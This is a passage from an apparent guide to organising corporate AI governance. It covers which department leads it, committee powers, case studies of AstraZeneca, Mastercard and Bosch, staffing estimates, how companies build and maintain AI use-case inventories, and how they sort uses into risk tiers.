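In the same survey, privacy departments and legal and compliance departments each led AI governance in 22 per cent of organisations. IT led in 17 per cent, data governance in 10, ethics and compliance in 6, security in 5 and risk management in 4. The most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel in 23 per cent, the chief executive in 17 and the chief information officer in 14. The IAPP's surveys probably reach privacy staff more easily than others, so the true share led by privacy departments may be lower.

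**Risk management** is the natural place for AI governance in a bank. Risk officers are used to objecting, have no sales target, and often already employ the model validators. But they tend to think of the bank's losses first, and their procedures rarely suit language models. Outside finance, a risk department may have only two people, who keep a list of risks and have never stopped a project.

**Legal and privacy departments** have the advantage of already having a form, a procedure and a contact in most departments, because since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required them to find out which systems process personal data and assess the risky ones. IBM added AI to a programme it had built to track privacy assessments. But a privacy officer may overlook systems that use no personal data, such as a camera that checks gas-tight welds, and few lawyers can test a model.

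Privacy departments are also short of staff. In the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, 80 per cent of respondents had taken on extra duties, and 68 per cent of those, or more than half of all respondents, had taken on AI governance. ISACA's survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals (2026) found that the median privacy team shrank from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026, and half of the respondents expected a smaller budget within a year. A company that gives AI to its privacy team may be doing so to avoid the cost of a new team.

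**Technology departments** know the systems, control access to them and can switch them off. They usually see a purchase before anybody else does. But the chief information officer is normally judged on delivering new systems, so a reviewer in that department who delays a launch is delaying the boss's project. IT-led functions made up 17 per cent of Sentinella and colleagues' sample but 21 per cent of the functions that complained of lacking a clear mandate. Respondents from IT-led functions were also less confident of complying with the AI Act than those from privacy-led functions, although their confidence may not reflect how well they comply.

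**Quality departments** are an option mainly for drug makers and manufacturers. A drug maker's quality unit can already reject a batch, and it keeps records that would satisfy an inspector. But its authority is usually limited to activities covered by GxP rules, which do not include recruitment or marketing. It may also impose too much procedure. If staff have to write a validation plan before they can use AI to summarise a meeting, some will use private accounts instead, a form of shadow AI. The IAPP's results do not list quality as a separate category, so they do not show how many companies choose this option.

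Internal audit should not run the function, because it has to check the function's work later.

Which department runs AI governance often depends on who was at the company at the time. At Randstad, a staffing company, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of machine learning in 2018 and brought in IT. After the chief technology officer left, the programme moved further from IT and towards privacy and compliance. Sentinella and colleagues suspect that some executives also put AI governance in a department they already control.

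It is better to choose the executive in charge by what they would lose by refusing a request. At the boiler maker, the head of lending would lose loans and the chief information officer a project, while the general counsel would lose very little. But a neutral executive does not help much if the governance staff have growth targets, which conflict with their governance role when they have to refuse a request. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes an IAPP survey of more than 600 people between April and June 2025, which covered privacy, security and AI together. An infographic that the IAPP (2025) published from that survey put the share tasked with technological innovation or business growth at 74 per cent.

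### Central, federated and mixed structures

In a **central** structure, one team reviews every use of AI in the company. The team applies the same standard everywhere, and the company doesn't have to split its few model-testing specialists among divisions. But requests queue up, and a reviewer at head office may not know local details, such as that a welding line uses a different alloy on certain days.

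In a **federated** structure, each business area reviews its own uses of AI under common principles. The reviewers know the work and can answer quickly. However, they usually report to the manager who wants the system, and two areas can rate the same tool differently. An area with few technical staff may do hardly any review.

Large companies often use a mixed structure, in which a central team writes the rules and reviews the riskiest uses while local staff handle the rest. IBM has a core team in its Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, and compliance specialists in the business units who help with assessments. At TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, executives appoint "data stewards" in each area, who get special training and help their colleagues submit AI impact assessments.

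A mixed structure depends on local staff sending the right cases to the centre, but they can save weeks by calling a use low-risk. The centre can discourage misclassification by checking a random sample. If local staff have approved 200 uses as low-risk and ten are misclassified, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the ten. Finding one would reveal the problem, but most of the others would stay in operation until somebody looked for them.

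There is little evidence on which structure is most common. The *2025 State of Enterprise Data Governance Report* (2025) is based on a survey of only 14 people, which asked about data rather than AI. Five described their structure as central, five as federated and four as hybrid.

### What the committee may decide

In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 39 per cent of organisations had a committee that dealt with AI, alone or alongside other topics. Such a committee sits below the board of directors and consists of managers from areas such as legal, security, IT and the business units. It is hard to tell a committee's powers from its name, and they can range from commenting on a proposal to shutting down a live system.

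A committee that can only advise works fast, its members can speak freely, and the business owner clearly remains accountable. But the owner can ignore it. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, had an outside ethics board of this kind. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it was developing such drones for schools. The board had no formal way to stop the project, and its members could influence the company only by resigning. Nine of them did, and Axon paused the project.

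Boston Consulting Group's council of senior executives gives "review and guidance" on all high-risk uses, a phrase that could mean either advice or approval. IBM's AI Ethics Board is responsible for decisions on AI ethics policies and practices. At Randstad, a steering committee makes the key decisions about AI, and a separate Data Ethics Advisory Board examines ethical questions on its own initiative or when the committee asks. The company thinks this separation lets both bodies act faster.

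Giving a committee a veto also creates problems. The owner of a failed system can say that the committee approved it. Members who gain nothing from a launch may keep asking for more documents, because nobody will blame them for a useful tool that the company did not buy. A committee that meets monthly delays every project by up to a month, even if approval takes ten minutes. The committee also cannot veto systems that nobody submits to it.

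A company can also let the owner overrule the committee, but only in writing and with a named executive's signature. The boiler maker's head of lending could then use the credit model despite an objection, provided the chief executive signed a page describing it. This keeps the decision with someone who can weigh the business case and leaves a record for the auditor, but it works badly if the chief executive signs every request.

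The company should write down the committee's powers, including who may stop a live system between meetings. It also has to decide what happens if the committee misses its deadline. Approving late cases by default means an overworked committee approves proposals it has never read, while refusing them lets any member block a project by not turning up. Sending late cases to a named executive avoids both problems and soon shows that executive whether the committee has enough time.

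### AstraZeneca, 2020 to 2022

The most detailed public account of a company setting up such a function is about AstraZeneca, the British-Swedish drug maker, which had over 76,000 employees at the time. It used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and prioritise reports of side effects.

AstraZeneca's sustainability team led the first work on a set of AI principles. It took more than six months because the company consulted executives, senior developers, the heads of business areas and outside academics. The board published the principles in November 2020. They committed the company to AI that is private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial.

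AstraZeneca's business areas operate largely independently, so the company let each of them develop its own governance structure as long as it was consistent with the principles. Four company-wide measures supported the local ones:

- a compliance document broke each principle down into more concrete commitments;
- an online "playbook", which the research division's data office wrote and kept up to date, guided staff through developing, testing and deploying AI, and summarised the regulations for different uses;
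- an internal advisory service gave ethical guidance, helped teams apply the principles and monitored the governance of projects, while an AI resolution board reviewed high-risk uses;
- an outside firm audited the arrangements in the last quarter of 2021.

AstraZeneca spent many meetings on what counted as AI. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks. Some managers and statisticians replied that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years, and one manager said their team did large-scale analytics, not AI. The company stopped looking for a definition and listed examples instead. An ordinary statistical test during data analysis was out of scope, but an automated one that assigned patients to arms of a clinical trial was in scope. The examples helped people decide whether their own projects were in scope, but they did not give the company an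 inventory of its AI projects, so the auditors relied on the business areas to choose which projects to audit.

AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the 14-week audit, and a large, unnamed professional services firm carried it out. The auditors interviewed staff and read documents to examine the company's governance as a whole and some individual projects in depth. They asked open questions rather than working through a checklist, and they did not test any models or inspect any code or data. One participant said of the discussions about documentation, "I don't see what this has to do with AI".

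The auditors found that business areas understood risk differently. Research staff mostly thought of patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. A year after the board had published the principles, some parts of the company still did not know that the compliance document existed. This matters a great deal in a federated structure, because business areas need to know about the document to build local rules on it.

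Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed these events for 12 months. They attended weekly meetings, read working papers and interviewed 18 people, taking notes rather than recordings. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship through the University of Oxford. The researchers disclosed this and told the company that they would work independently. They found some interviewees through earlier ones, however, so critics of the programme may have been harder to reach. A shorter companion paper, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, is less independent because three of its five authors worked for AstraZeneca and had helped to run the programme.

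Both papers report how much staff time the work took, which is rare. About four full-time staff coordinated the programme, or one for every 19,000 employees. AstraZeneca's staff spent around 2,000 hours on the audit, equivalent to nearly four people working full time for the 14 weeks, and the company also paid the auditors' fee. Mökander and Floridi call the audit "relatively light-touch", so one that included technical tests would have taken more time and money. The figure of four staff excludes the hours that managers and developers spent on local work, which may well have exceeded the coordinators' hours.

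Mökander and Floridi studied how the company set up its governance but did not measure how that governance affected the AI systems. They do not report how many uses the resolution board saw, changed or refused, so it is unclear from this case whether the board was strong. There is better evidence of how the audit affected the organisation. Managers who knew the audit was coming talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas hurried to set up procedures they could show the auditors. Some staff worried that preparing for the audit had become the main purpose.

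AstraZeneca's later public statements are mostly about speed and training. In an interview with CDO Magazine, AstraZeneca executive Brian Dummann described an "AI Accelerator", which brings technology, legal, compliance and governance staff together to review uses in hours or days instead of weeks or months. His team is also merging the privacy, security and AI assessments, so that staff fill in one form and reviewers decide where to look further. The business school IMD reports a company-wide training programme with an accreditation in generative AI. These changes address two weaknesses of the earlier arrangement, duplicated reviews and staff who did not know the rules, but faster reviews could also be less thorough.

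### Mastercard and Bosch

Mastercard chose a more centralised structure. Its privacy and data strategy departments worked together for almost five years, first on the General Data Protection Regulation and then on AI, before the company combined their work in one AI governance programme in 2022. Sentinella and colleagues describe a small core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists.

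The team screens AI projects from every department as part of the company's general risk management. It focuses on those that use personal data or could affect people, society or the company's reputation, and brings in specialists for specific risks, such as an intellectual property lawyer for a copyright problem. Potentially high-risk projects go to an AI and Data Council of senior leaders. Its co-chairs are the chief AI and data officer, who has a professional reason to want more AI, and the chief privacy officer, who has a reason to be careful. If they disagree, someone above them has to decide.

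According to the published account, the council "reviews" high-risk projects and, with the core team, advises departments on what they need to do, but the account doesn't mention a veto. Departments in a company used to dealing with bank regulators may take such advice seriously, while those at the boiler maker might ignore it. The account comes from Mastercard itself, describes no failed projects or disputes, and doesn't give the size of the "small" team.

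Manufacturers have published less about their internal organisation. Bosch, the German maker of car parts, appliances and industrial equipment, issued a code of ethics for AI in February 2020. Its central rule is that AI should not make decisions affecting people without human control, and it gives developers three ways to achieve this. People can use the AI purely as a tool and decide what to do with its results. They can override its decisions while it runs. Where there is no time for that, as in emergency braking, engineers set limits in advance and check afterwards whether the system kept to them.

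Bosch wrote its AI code of ethics for its products, so the code mainly addresses the company as a provider. It is still useful to a factory that deploys AI, because it ties responsibility to the point at which people control a system's decisions. A supervisor who can overrule the inspection camera needs the authority to do so during a shift, and if nobody can overrule it, the engineers who set its limits are responsible for those limits. But the code doesn't cover who inside Bosch may refuse to use a system. AstraZeneca and Mastercard have published more about that, so a manufacturer designing a committee will learn more from them.

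Bosch also announced courses for almost 20,000 employees over two years, with different versions for managers, engineers and AI developers. Training by role also makes sense for companies that deploy AI, because plant managers need to know when to refuse a system and operators when to distrust its output.

### Team size, budget and skills

Most AI governance teams are small. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 78 per cent of organisations expected to need between one and ten people for AI governance over the following year, and 13 per cent expected to need between 11 and 20. A few very large organisations pulled the average up to 9.8. Only 8 per cent were recruiting an AI governance professional, so most companies apparently planned to add the work to existing employees' jobs.

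The same respondents were unhappy with their budgets. Overall, 64 per cent considered the budget for AI governance insufficient and 18 per cent considered it sufficient. People who run a function nearly always want more money for it, but the answers varied with the size of the budget:

| AI governance budget (US dollars) | Insufficient | Sufficient | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 100,000 | 64% | 12% | 24% |
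| 100,000 to 999,999 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| 1 million to 4.9 million | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| More than 5 million | 31% | 62% | 8% |

In a 2024 survey, about two thirds of the AI governance functions in privacy, legal and IT departments had budgets under $100,000, which in many countries pays for one specialist at most. Most companies did not yet have agents to govern at the time. Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) counted one governance position for every seven positions in building AI. Vanta sells compliance software, so it benefits if companies believe there is a shortage of governance staff. The ratio is also hard to interpret, because one reviewer can cover many builders if most of what they build is harmless.

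A lack of knowledge is an obstacle, as well as a lack of money. In the IAPP's survey, 49 per cent of respondents said their organisation did not understand AI and the technologies behind it well enough, and the same share said it did not understand its legal obligations well enough. Fewer said they could not find qualified people, although the report gives two figures for this, 23.5 and 31 per cent.

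The IAPP has since tried to define what "qualified" means. *AI Governance Skills Framework* (Casovan, September 2026) uses public job profiles from January to July 2026 and earlier surveys to sort the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Many of the profiles overlapped, and Casovan warns that without clear boundaries, product, legal, engineering and policy teams will duplicate each other's work. Hardly any company outside the largest can hire eight specialists, so most have to decide which skills they need every week and which they can borrow.

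A rough estimate of the workload helps with that. Suppose the boiler maker has 120 use cases, of which 100 need one hour of review, 15 need 12 hours and five need 80 hours. The first round of reviews takes 680 hours. If vendors change each of the 20 more demanding systems twice a year, and checking each change takes a quarter of the original review time, the company needs another 290 hours. The total of 970 hours is about 60 per cent of one person's working year, and the five largest use cases take up more than half of it.

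Those five include the credit model and the refund agent, and testing them takes most of the hours. The boiler maker's lawyer can read the AI Act and the contracts, and its privacy officer can run the assessments, but neither can measure how often the agent approves a fraudulent claim. If the company can pay for only one new post, it should probably hire someone who can test systems. It could hire an outside firm to run the tests instead, but it would still need an employee who understands the results well enough to tell the head of customer service that the agent is not ready.

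## Building and keeping the inventory

The governance function uses the company's AI inventory, a list of its AI use cases, to decide what to review. The company also needs the inventory to answer urgent questions, such as which departments rely on a model after its vendor finds a flaw. Article 26 of the AI Act does not require private deployers to keep an inventory, but they need to know which high-risk systems they have in order to supervise them.

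In draft guidelines of November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asked financial institutions to identify where they use AI and to keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

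### Deciding what counts as AI

Many companies start from the definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which describes AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In mid-2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks manage AI risk, and its *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) concludes that even widely accepted definitions leave considerable ambiguity. Logistic regression, for example, is a decades-old method of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a default. People commonly class it as both AI and ordinary statistics.

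A wide definition catches more systems but creates more work. If the boiler maker counted every spreadsheet with a trend line, it might have 2,000 entries. Recording them at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours, nearly a third of one person's working year, and almost all of the entries would be harmless. A narrow definition takes less work but can leave out systems that matter. If the boiler maker listed only generative AI, it would miss the credit bureau's scoring model, which affects who gets a loan. A manager could also avoid a review under a narrow definition by calling a tool "analytics".

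Most of the banks that MAS reviewed extended the definitions in their model risk policies, and some considered whether a system's output is uncertain. The revised US guidance does not cover chatbots and agents, so an American bank that relied only on the guidance's definitions would now leave those systems out of its inventory.

A company can also list examples of what is in and out of scope, as AstraZeneca did when its staff could not agree on a definition. For a company with both a factory and a clinical trial, the list might look like this:

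| Example | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's routine t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain | No | The analyst reads the result and decides what to do |
| Software that automatically assigns patients to the arms of a trial | Yes | The output affects patients without anyone deciding case by case |
| A fixed rule that blocks refunds above €200 | No | It always gives the same result, though it belongs in the refund agent's entry as a control |
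| A credit score based on logistic regression | Yes | The method is old, but the score affects who gets a loan |
| An office assistant that summarises internal meetings | Yes, in one shared entry | Many teams do the same low-stakes thing |
| The same assistant ranking job applicants | Yes, in its own entry | It affects people's chances of a job |

Staff can apply examples more easily than an abstract definition, and the examples lead them to consider what a system's output does rather than the technique behind it. But no list of examples covers every new product, so somebody has to rule on doubtful cases and add each ruling to the list. In banks, the model risk function often makes the final decision. A company can combine a fairly wide definition with such a list, but the AI Act's own definition still applies, whatever the company calls a system.

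It also has to decide what each entry stands for. *Singapore*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that "AI" in the MAS draft could mean a model, a system or a use case. At the boiler maker, the vendor's language model is a model, the chatbot software built on it is a system, and answering customers' questions is a use case. Listing use cases and linking each one to its system and model makes sense, because otherwise the personnel department could start using the office assistant to rank applicants without any change to the inventory.

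### Five ways of finding systems

**Self-declaration** means asking people to report the AI they use. ISO 42001 Consultant, a consultant's website, recommends surveying every business unit leader and head of IT as the most effective method its author has used. HumanXAI (2026) instead suggests an anonymous questionnaire for employees. Anonymity gives employees less reason to hide the tools they use, but the company then does not learn who could own each inventory entry. Many people also do not know that their software contains AI, so asking "Does any program you use score, rank, recommend or draft something?" will probably get better answers than "Do you use AI?"

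Some banks go further and have managers formally confirm what AI their units use, a practice called attestation. This gives managers a reason to check, but also a reason not to admit later that they missed something.

**Purchasing records** include invoices, software licences and expense claims. They usually identify a budget, and therefore a possible owner. They don't show free tools, subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, or AI features added to software the company has already bought. A vague line on a card statement, such as "software, €20", can also hide an AI tool.

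**Network and login logs** show what staff connect to. RiskTemplate's *Shadow AI* (2026), a blog post by a seller of risk templates, advises companies to search the past 90 days of DNS queries (the requests a computer sends to look up a website's address) for the domains of known AI tools. Login records can also show which outside applications employees have allowed to read their company email or files. The logs do not show what an employee used an AI website for, and they miss private phones on mobile networks. In Germany, the boiler maker would probably need its works council's agreement before using logs in a way that could identify individual employees.

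**Software scans** list the programs and browser extensions on company computers. Scans of the company's own code can find AI libraries and the keys that programs use to call outside models. Neither kind of scan covers tools that run entirely in a browser, or employees' own devices. Factories often exclude production equipment from scanning because a scan can disrupt an old controller, so an engineer may have to walk the line and write down what is there.

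**Contract review** means reading agreements and asking vendors what their products contain. It is slow, and many contracts predate the vendor's use of AI. It also misses tools the company has no contract for.

The three hardest kinds of AI to find are features in existing software, shadow AI and agents that employees build themselves. The methods differ in how well they work for each:

| Method | AI switched on in existing software | Shadow AI | Agents made by staff |
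|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | If staff recognise it as AI | If staff do not fear punishment | If the maker answers |
| Purchasing records | No, the company has already paid | Only if somebody claims the cost | Rarely, if the platform is already licensed |
| Network and login logs | Rarely, since traffic goes to the usual vendor | On company networks and accounts | If they connect to an unfamiliar service |
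| Software scans | Sometimes, through settings | Installed programs and extensions | Those on company computers |
| Contract review | If the vendor discloses it | No | No |

### Features in existing software and staff-built agents

An opinion article in CDO Magazine describes how AI can enter a bank without a request or purchase that would prompt a review. Core banking and fraud platforms include scoring models in their standard releases, and companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce include AI features in their platforms, many of which are on by default or activated during an upgrade.

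The most detailed guidance on this problem comes from MindForge, an industry project that MAS leads. In March 2026 it published a 173-page handbook on managing AI risk, written by a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and capital market firms, with other industry partners. The handbook warns that vendors may add AI to products that had none. According to Fintech News Singapore, the handbook recommends asking vendors whether a product includes AI or connects to it, particularly when a contract is up for renewal. It also includes an "AI Card", a form on which the vendor describes the model, its intended use, its technical limitations, how the customer can monitor it, and its training data. A company can copy much of a completed card into its inventory.

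Renewals may be years apart, though, so somebody also has to read the release notes when software changes. At the boiler maker, that could be the IT employee who manages the office software. She can keep new AI features off until the governance function has decided whether they need an inventory entry. That won't work when a vendor changes the software on its own servers and gives customers no way to turn the new features off.

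Agents made by staff are even easier to overlook. Suppose a purchasing clerk at the boiler maker uses an agent builder in the office software to compare invoices with orders and email suppliers about differences. The company already pays for the licence, so no new bill arrives. The agent runs on the vendor's servers, so a scan of the clerk's computer finds nothing unusual. It may also send the emails under her name. The best place to look is the software's administrator account, which can often list the agents that employees have built on the platform. That list will not include an agent that an engineer runs on a laptop with a privately bought API key.

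At a June 2026 roundtable, risk and AI governance staff questioned whether a bank's traditional model inventory could capture office assistants, local agents and workflows that users configure themselves. They said a tool may begin as research support, become a recurring workflow and later shape an operational decision. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, which reports the discussion, is a sponsored article. The trade publication Risk.net held the event with Cisco, which sells network and security products. Cisco benefits if companies conclude that they need live monitoring, but the observation about workflows is plausible regardless.

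The participants preferred tiered controls to a single inventory for everything. The boiler maker could let employees experiment under one shared entry with agents that only read and draft, but require a separate entry before an agent runs on a schedule, serves other people, or sends or changes anything. The clerk's agent would need its own entry before emailing any supplier.

### Shadow AI

Protiviti's *AI Pulse* (2026) defines shadow AI as the use of AI tools, models or AI-enabled features without formal approval, visibility or governance controls, which can include features in approved software. BriefGlance's *47% of Large Enterprises Lack Visibility Into Employee AI Use* reports that Protiviti surveyed 345 executives, board members and IT leaders in February 2026. Among organisations with more than $5 billion in revenue, 47 per cent lacked full visibility of the AI tools that employees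 use. Protiviti also reports that 65 per cent had problems with shadow AI. Protiviti sells advice on risk, so it gains if companies worry about such gaps. However, the 47 per cent may be too low. Full visibility would include private phones, which few companies can monitor, so some of the executives who reported no gap were probably overconfident.

Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a survey of employees in which three quarters of those who used shadow AI admitted to sharing possibly sensitive information with unapproved tools, most often employee data, customer data and internal documents. Of the same group, 57 per cent said their direct managers knew. If those employees are right, a company could find much of its shadow AI by surveying only its managers, provided that they can report it without getting into trouble for having tolerated it.

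The survey also suggests why employees use unapproved tools. While 52 per cent had approved AI tools from their employer, only 33 per cent said those tools fully met their needs. The consulting firm KPMG's *Shadow AI already here* similarly argues that staff choose shadow AI because it is faster, easier and less restrictive. The explanation is plausible, though KPMG also sells advice on AI. If the boiler maker blocks a popular chatbot without offering a decent alternative, some employees will switch to their phones, and the company will no longer see that use in its network logs.

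An amnesty can help at the start. The boiler maker could give staff six weeks to declare, without consequences, any tool they use, and promise an answer on each within ten working days. If it refuses a tool, it should name an alternative where one exists. The amnesty creates a burst of work for the governance function, but it identifies an owner for each declared use, which no log can do.

### Estimating how many tools are missing

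A company can estimate how many AI systems are missing from its inventory by comparing two lists of its systems. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Consider an illustrative company larger than the boiler maker. Its purchasing records show 120 AI tools, its network logs show 90, and 60 tools appear in both. The company therefore knows of 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 tools. The purchasing records contain 60 of the 90 tools in the logs, or two thirds. If they also contain two thirds of all the company's tools, the total is

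120 × 90 / 60 = 180.

About 30 tools would then be on neither list.

The calculation assumes that a tool's chance of appearing in the logs is the same whether or not it appears in the purchasing records. Privately bought tools break this assumption. If an employee pays for a chatbot herself and uses it on her own phone, it appears in neither the purchasing records nor the logs.

The error can be large. Suppose the purchasing records contain all 120 tools the company bought, and the logs contain half of those. The other 30 tools in the logs must be free or privately bought. If the logs also contain half of all free and privately bought tools, there are 60 such tools, and the estimate of 180 is right. But if employees mostly use these tools on their phones and the logs contain only one in five, there are 150. The company then has 270 tools in total, and 120 of them are on neither list, four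 times the 30 it estimated.

Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. The company can miss a match when an invoice carries a reseller's name but the log shows the tool's web address. If it overlooked ten of the 60 matches, it would calculate 120 × 90 / 50 = 216. It should therefore match the names carefully and treat the result as a rough minimum for tools that employees use openly. The estimate doesn't cover AI features hidden in ordinary software or show how many use cases each tool has.

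### What to record

Long forms produce bad data. IF4IT's *Govern the Inventory of AI Use Cases*, a guide to best practice, lists 23 items as a minimum, including an evidence package. If every employee with a meeting-summary tool has to fill in 23 boxes, many will guess or not declare the tool at all. A company can start with about ten fields and ask for more when a use case turns out to be risky. For the boiler maker's refund agent, they could read:

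| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settles warranty claims by ordering parts and starting refunds |
| Owners | Head of customer service; an IT manager for technical matters |
| Status | Live |
| Users and people affected | Customer service staff; customers with a warranty claim |
| Approved scope | Warranty claims from customers in Germany only |
| System and vendor | Product name, vendor, underlying model and version |
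| Data | Claims, names, addresses and bank details |
| Output and human check | Parts orders and refunds; a person signs above €200 |
| Connected systems | Parts catalogue, payment system, email |
| Risk tier and legal duties | Set by the governance function |
| Approval and next review | Date, conditions and approver; date of next review |

The approved scope matters because systems tend to spread beyond it. MAS says a bank should not treat AI approved in one country as approved in others, where the data and assumptions may differ. The version matters legally as well as for testing, because a significant redesign can end the credit model's exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules, so the boiler maker should also record when and how the credit bureau last changed its model.

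The owner should be a person or a defined role, as the security consultancy RockCyber's *AI model inventory requirements* recommends, because a team name does not identify who is accountable. If a system has no obvious owner, the company can ask whoever pays for it, then whoever uses its output. If nobody accepts ownership within a month, IT can announce a date for switching the system off. This usually produces an owner quickly, but IT should first check that no safety or payment process depends on the system.

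An agent needs further fields because it can do damage without anybody acting on its output. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in measuring such risks, proposed several of them in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The refund agent's entry should include:

- **Permissions:** which actions it can take, the maximum value of each, and how many it can take in a given time. A €200 limit per refund does not prevent 400 wrong refunds in a weekend, but a daily total would.
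- **Tools and reach:** which programs it can operate, how many records it can read and how sensitive they are, and whom it can contact outside the company.
- **Credentials:** how it proves its identity to other systems. NHIMG, a group that covers the security of software accounts, distinguishes static credentials, such as a key that works until somebody changes it, from short-lived tokens and access delegated by a person. With delegated access, the agent may be able to open everything that the employee can open.
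- **Stop procedure:** who may stop it, how, at what hours, and how staff will handle claims in the meantime.
- **Recovery:** how long it takes to detect a wrong action and reverse it. Staff can cancel a parts order the same afternoon, but a refund may be hard to recover once the customer has it.

The inventory should record who holds a credential and when it expires, but never the key or password itself, because anyone who read it there could act as the agent. MAS plans to consult financial firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*), so banks in Singapore may have to add fields later.

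### Inventories at DBS, BlackRock and other financial firms

Most banks in the 2024 MAS review kept a formal AI inventory. They typically put AI models in their regular model inventories and added tags or fields for AI. For AI from outside suppliers, some also recorded the provider, the model version and the endpoints (the addresses the bank's software uses to reach the model). MAS chose the banks and was looking for good practices to share, so other financial firms may well have been doing less.

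One unnamed bank in the review built a use-case inventory by combining information from its AI model inventory with its records of data, technology and operational controls, so that staff could see which assets and controls were linked to each AI model. This takes more work at the start because the records have to use the same names for the same things, but it avoids asking business units for facts that another department already has.

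DBS, a large Singaporean bank, tracks all its AI models in a central repository throughout their life cycle and assesses each use case against legal, security and ethical requirements. One such use case is CodeBuddy, a generative AI coding assistant that DBS built itself and introduced in phases. DBS's account is one of four case studies published alongside the MindForge handbook, and the others are from Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*).

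BlackRock, the American asset manager, added to its existing controls for information security, third-party risk and models to cover AI. Its representative Marko Milek said the MindForge framework also supports AI cataloguing, according to QA Financial's *MAS sets global AI testing benchmark*. DBS and BlackRock were both describing their own work in a project led by MAS, so neither had much reason to point out gaps.

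A central list of models suits a bank that has many models and staff who already maintain such lists. The boiler maker trained only one of its models itself, so the same approach would give its governance function good documentation of that camera model and little information about everything the company bought. The company would do better to start with use cases and take what it can from the IT department's software register and the privacy officer's list of systems that process personal data.

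### Keeping the inventory current and retiring entries

Few companies seem to have finished their inventories. *AI inventory essentials*, which PA Consulting published in February 2026 with the law firm Davis Polk (2026) and the software company OneTrust, surveyed 70 organisations. It found that 7 per cent, or about five, had fully implemented an inventory, while 90 per cent expected their number of use cases to more than double in the near term. These results call for caution because the sample is small, PA sells help with building inventories, and OneTrust sells software for them. But if the respondents are right about growth, an inventory that is complete today will soon contain less than half of a company's uses unless somebody keeps adding to it.

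The easiest way to keep an inventory current is to tie it to things staff already need. The boiler maker's purchasing department can refuse to pay for an AI tool that has no inventory number, and IT can refuse to issue credentials to an agent without one. Personnel can notify the governance function when a system's owner leaves. The entry should be reviewed again when the system gets more sensitive data, more autonomy or wider access. None of this catches a free tool on a private phone, so the company still has to repeat the survey and the log search, perhaps once a year.

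Small companies can begin with a spreadsheet or an existing asset register, as AI Forum New Zealand's *Develop an AI System Inventory* advises. MAS found that a small number of banks still used spreadsheets to track AI, and it considered spreadsheets more prone to problems such as outdated records. One person can keep a 40-row spreadsheet up to date, but a few hundred use cases with several owners and frequent model changes need software that sends reminders and records who changed what.

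If 5 per cent of inventory entries go out of date each quarter and nobody corrects them, about 19 per cent will be wrong after a year. The governance function can measure the error rate by checking 20 random entries with their owners. It should also pick 20 live systems from logs or invoices and look for them in the inventory, because checking existing entries doesn't reveal missing ones.

Pilots need an end date for the same reason. If the boiler maker tries a new chatbot for three months, the chatbot's entry should then change to "live" or "retired" rather than stay at "pilot" while customers use it every day.

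When the company retires a system, the owner first checks whether anything else depends on its output. IT then removes its access and cancels its credentials, and the purchasing department ends the contract and has the vendor return or delete the data. A month later, somebody checks the logs for remaining activity. If the boiler maker stopped using the refund agent but left its key active, anyone who obtained the key might still be able to start refunds.

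The inventory should keep entries for retired models, marked as retired, with the dates of use and the versions that ran. An applicant may complain about a refused loan a year after the lender replaced its credit model, and the lender will need to know which model produced the score.

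## Sorting uses by risk

The boiler maker cannot examine all 120 entries in its inventory with equal care, so its governance function sorts them into risk tiers. Regulators in the United States and Singapore published three methods for doing this in autumn 2026. How a company combines its scores matters as much as what it scores, because a poorly chosen rule can rank a drafting tool above an agent that pays out money.

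### What a tier decides

A tier decides how deeply reviewers examine a use, who may approve it and how soon they look at it again. The boiler maker's staffing estimate assumed 100 uses that need one hour of review, 15 that need 12 hours and five that need 80. Its rules could look like this:

| Tier | First review | Who approves | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One hour, to check the inventory entry and the permissions | A trained reviewer in the department | After a change, or within two years |
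| Medium | 12 hours, including tests on real examples | The head of the AI governance function | After each vendor change, or within a year |
| High | 80 hours, including attempts to make the system fail | The committee | After each vendor change, or within six months |

Rating every use high would not be safer. If the boiler maker moved its 15 medium uses up a tier, the first round of reviews would grow from 680 hours to 1,700, which is more than one person works in a year. The reviewers would have to hurry, and the credit model would probably get less attention.

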